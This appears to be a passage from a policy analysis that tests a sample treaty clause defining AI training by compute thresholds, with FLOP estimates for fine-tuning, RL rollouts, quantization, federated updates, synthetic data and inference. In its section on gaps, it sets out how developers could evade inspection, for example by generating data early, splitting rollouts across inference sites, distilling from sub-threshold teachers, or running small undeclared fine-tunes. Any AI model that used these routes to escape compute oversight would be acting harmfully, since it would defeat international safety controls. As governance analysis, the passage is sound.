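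The exceptions resemble those in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would let the technical body authorise work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology even above the strictest threshold. The sample clause also requires that types and quantities fit the purpose.

### Seven activities under two tests

The bare weight-change test has no threshold, so it can only sort activities into training and everything else. The compute figures below are estimates. Most come from the rule of thumb in the European guidelines, which counts six operations per weight for each word fragment in training and two in inference. *GradAlign* (2026) uses the same rule.

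| Activity | FLOP | Weight-change test | Full clause | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a large model | $10^{25}$ | Training | Prohibited | Optimisation changes the weights, and the run is ten times the ceiling. |
| Fine-tuning an older open model | $5 \times 10^{22}$ | Training | Needs approval | The run lies between the approval level and the $10^{23}$ ceiling for older models. |
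| Reinforcement learning that mostly generates outputs | $3 \times 10^{22}$ | Training | Needs approval | The updates alone would fall below the approval level, but paragraph 2 adds the outputs and their scoring. |
| Serving a fixed model with very long prompts | $10^{17}$ per prompt | Not training | Not training | The weights stay the same however long the prompt is. |
| Compressing a model to lower precision | $10^{16}$ | Training | Excepted | The weights change, but only to reproduce the original model's outputs in less memory. |
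| Nightly updates on ten million phones | $2 \times 10^{23}$ a year in total | Training | Excepted if the updates stay on the phones | Each phone does very little, but merging the updates would turn them into one large run. |
| Generating data for a later run | $10^{23}$ for a trillion word fragments | Not training | Counts towards the later run | Generation changes no weights, but paragraph 2 charges the work to the run that learns from it. |

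The most useful differences between the two tests are in how they treat compression and synthetic data. The bare test covers compression that is a harmless conversion and misses synthetic data that contributes heavily to a new model. The clause excludes the first and covers the second, but some of its results depend on facts that inspectors would struggle to establish.

### Large runs and modified models

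Pre-training is the easy case. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, describes a suitable example in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one word fragment, and it trained on 33 trillion fragments. The pre-training therefore took about

$$6 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

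This is far from the largest run. Epoch AI gives that place to Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

Fine-tuning is harder to classify because the same work can fall above or below a compute limit. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 56 billion word fragments each. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning the model with 70 billion weights took about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and the one with 405 billion took about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$. The clause would allow the smaller run with approval and prohibit the larger, although they differed mainly in the size of the starting model. That is defensible if larger models are more dangerous to improve, but a developer could fairly call it arbitrary.

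Many modifications would need no approval. *mSFT* (2026) puts the whole post-training of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, at about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, compared with $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ for its pre-training. This exemption is a weakness if a small modification can teach a model something dangerous. Scher and Thiergart expect substantial danger to come from post-training or inference on existing models, and they doubt that the size of a training run will remain a good enough proxy for risk. Drafters could lower the approval level to $10^{21}$ FLOP, but a single server with eight H100s can do that many operations in about 35 hours, so inspectors would have to review the code and data of a very large number of university laboratories and small companies.

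An operator could also fail to declare the fine-tune in the table. A hundred H100s could finish it in six days, and a site that small would not trigger the presumption. Lowering the threshold to 16 H100s, the limit Scher and colleagues set for unmonitored clusters, would close most of this gap, but it would also require states to find and monitor many more small sites.

### Generating outputs for a run to learn from

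*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* offers a convenient way to see what paragraph 2 does. The 2026 paper divides the compute of a reinforcement learning run into three parts:

$$F_{\text{total}} = F_{\text{rollout}} + F_{\text{update}} + F_{\text{reward}}.$$

Suppose a model with $N$ weights writes $T$ word fragments, a scoring model of the same size reads them all, and the developer trains on the most useful quarter. The updates then account for

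$$\frac{6N(T/4)}{2NT + 6N(T/4) + 2NT} \approx 27\%$$

of the total. In a run of $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, that is about $8 \times 10^{21}$, which is below the approval level. Counting only the updates would therefore let the run go ahead unseen.

The size is realistic. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training a model to operate computers on 512 H200 chips for about five days, with half of the chips used to generate outputs. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100. If the chips averaged 30% of that speed, which is only a guess, the run would come to about $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

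Paragraph 2 can also count too much computation. The method in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* trains a small model to suggest ideas to a much larger one, whose weights stay fixed. For each problem, the large model writes 1,024 answers and a judge assesses each of them before the small model learns anything. Paragraph 2 counts all of this computation toward the small model and might require approval for a fairly harmless helper. Drafters could discount computation by models whose weights stay fixed, but developers could then move most of a run's computation into such models.

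Finding the computation is a separate problem, because generation can happen away from the machines that update the model. The system in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) generates outputs on separate, standard inference servers. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), generating machines can also join or leave while training continues. An inspector who visited a site that housed just the generating machines would see only inference.

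How often a server loads new weights would help show whether it is part of a training run. The Qwen-CUA run made 1,000 updates in five days, or about one every seven minutes, and allowed the generating copies to fall at most four updates behind. Its servers therefore had to load new weights roughly every half hour. A server with a fixed model would keep the same weights for much longer, so a log of weight hashes would distinguish the two. However, every large inference site would need such logs, including sites that never take part in training, and the logs would reveal to rivals when a company updates its products.

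Generating synthetic data is the same activity with a longer delay before training. Teknium and colleagues used a training set of 19 billion word fragments, most of them newly generated. For part of it, they had models attempt tasks, checked the answers with about a thousand automatic tests and kept the answers that passed. This is close to reinforcement learning, except that generation finished before fine-tuning began. If the clause counted only outputs generated during a training run, an operator could avoid it by generating them a month earlier.

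The amounts can be large. If the DeepSeek model wrote a trillion word fragments, it would use about

$$2 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{12} \approx 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

But the verdict in the table is uncertain because it depends on why the operator generated the text. A company might answer customers' questions for a year and then decide to train on the answers. Under the sample wording, the computation that generated those answers probably doesn't count, because it served the customers first. Counting the computation behind all machine-written text that ends up in a training set would remove the question of purpose, but would also cover text from the public internet whose origin nobody knows. A treaty could instead require developers to keep records of where their data came from and let inspectors check them, but this could expose customers' conversations.

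The definition also leaves a gap for distillation. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and then used them as teachers for a single final model. Paragraph 2 counts the compute the teachers use to score the final model's outputs, but not the compute used to train the teachers. Ten teachers, each just below the ceiling, could together take nearly $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Adding that compute to the final model's total would close the gap, but anyone who bought generated data would then need the training history of every model that helped write it.

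### Small changes that add up

Compression is why the clause needs an exception as well as a narrower definition. Plain rounding falls outside paragraph 1 because it doesn't use a measured error to choose the new values, but better methods do. For example, GPTQ, described in *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026), converts 16-bit weights to 4-bit ones and chooses the new values to minimise the error in each layer. This is literally optimisation, although it involves no retraining.

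Calibration takes very little compute. Running a million word fragments through a model with 8 billion weights takes about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, less than two millionths of the approval level. Elhoushi and Johnson (2025) found that a single well-chosen text sample was enough to calibrate their method, *any4*. The clause would exempt both methods.

DeepSeek-V4 is a less clear case. Its developers simulated 4-bit weights during post-training, so the model adapted to the lower precision while also learning other things. The clause counts this as training because the result does more than reproduce an earlier model. But a developer might describe ordinary fine-tuning as compression. Inspectors could check by comparing the model's abilities before and after, but they would need access to the model itself. A cap on the FLOP allowed for compression would be much less intrusive, though a genuine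 conversion would occasionally need approval.

The phone example is a made-up calculation rather than a report of an existing service. Suppose each of ten million phones trains a model with a billion weights on 10,000 word fragments a night. One phone performs

$$6 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{4} = 6 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOP}$$

a night, and all of them together perform $6 \times 10^{20}$. If every phone keeps its own changes, the result is ten million slightly different models, none of which comes near a threshold. If the company collects the changes and merges them into one model, paragraph 4 adds them up. The total would pass the approval level after 17 nights and the ceiling for older models after 167.

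Nobody can inspect ten million phones. Inspectors could instead examine the company's central servers, which receive the merged updates, but those servers may also hold users' private data. Removing the exception would be simpler, but it would make the rule far too broad by bringing keyboards that learn their owners' habits into an agreement meant for large training runs.

### Inference that replaces training

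Both tests exclude serving a fixed model, even at great scale. DeepSeek-V4 accepts prompts of a million word fragments. Reading one such prompt takes about $10^{17}$ FLOP, not counting the extra work of relating distant parts of the text. Ten million of these prompts would take $10^{24}$ FLOP, the ceiling for training.

A long prompt can nevertheless have some of the same effects as training. An operator can fill it with manuals and worked examples, and the model will draw on them in its answers. DeepSeek's system can also save the processed form of a prompt on disk and reuse it for later requests that begin the same way. The model then has lasting access to new material without any change to its weights.

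Extra computation during use (inference) can compensate for a smaller training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only $10^{24}$, the ceiling in the sample clause, if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. A developer could train up to that limit and make up much of the difference with inference, which is probably the clause's most serious gap. The paper finds that none of the existing threshold rules it compares attaches an obligation to inference, and the sample clause doesn't either.

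A limit on inference per site would be easy to measure but would mainly restrict companies with many customers. A limit on the computation used for each answer would be better targeted, because it would distinguish one enormous effort on a single problem from ten million short conversations. But monitors would have to know which operations belonged to which request, and an operator could evade the limit by splitting a large task into many small ones. Detecting that might require reading what users ask.

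The clause would face a different difficulty if models began to update their weights while serving users. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions this kind of online learning as a direction for future work. Paragraph 1 would cover such training, but the run would have no natural end, so its total operations would rise until they passed any threshold. The annex could count operations over a fixed period, such as a year, instead of per run. Inspectors would then need continuous meters at every site that served such a model, and a developer could spread a prohibited run over several years.
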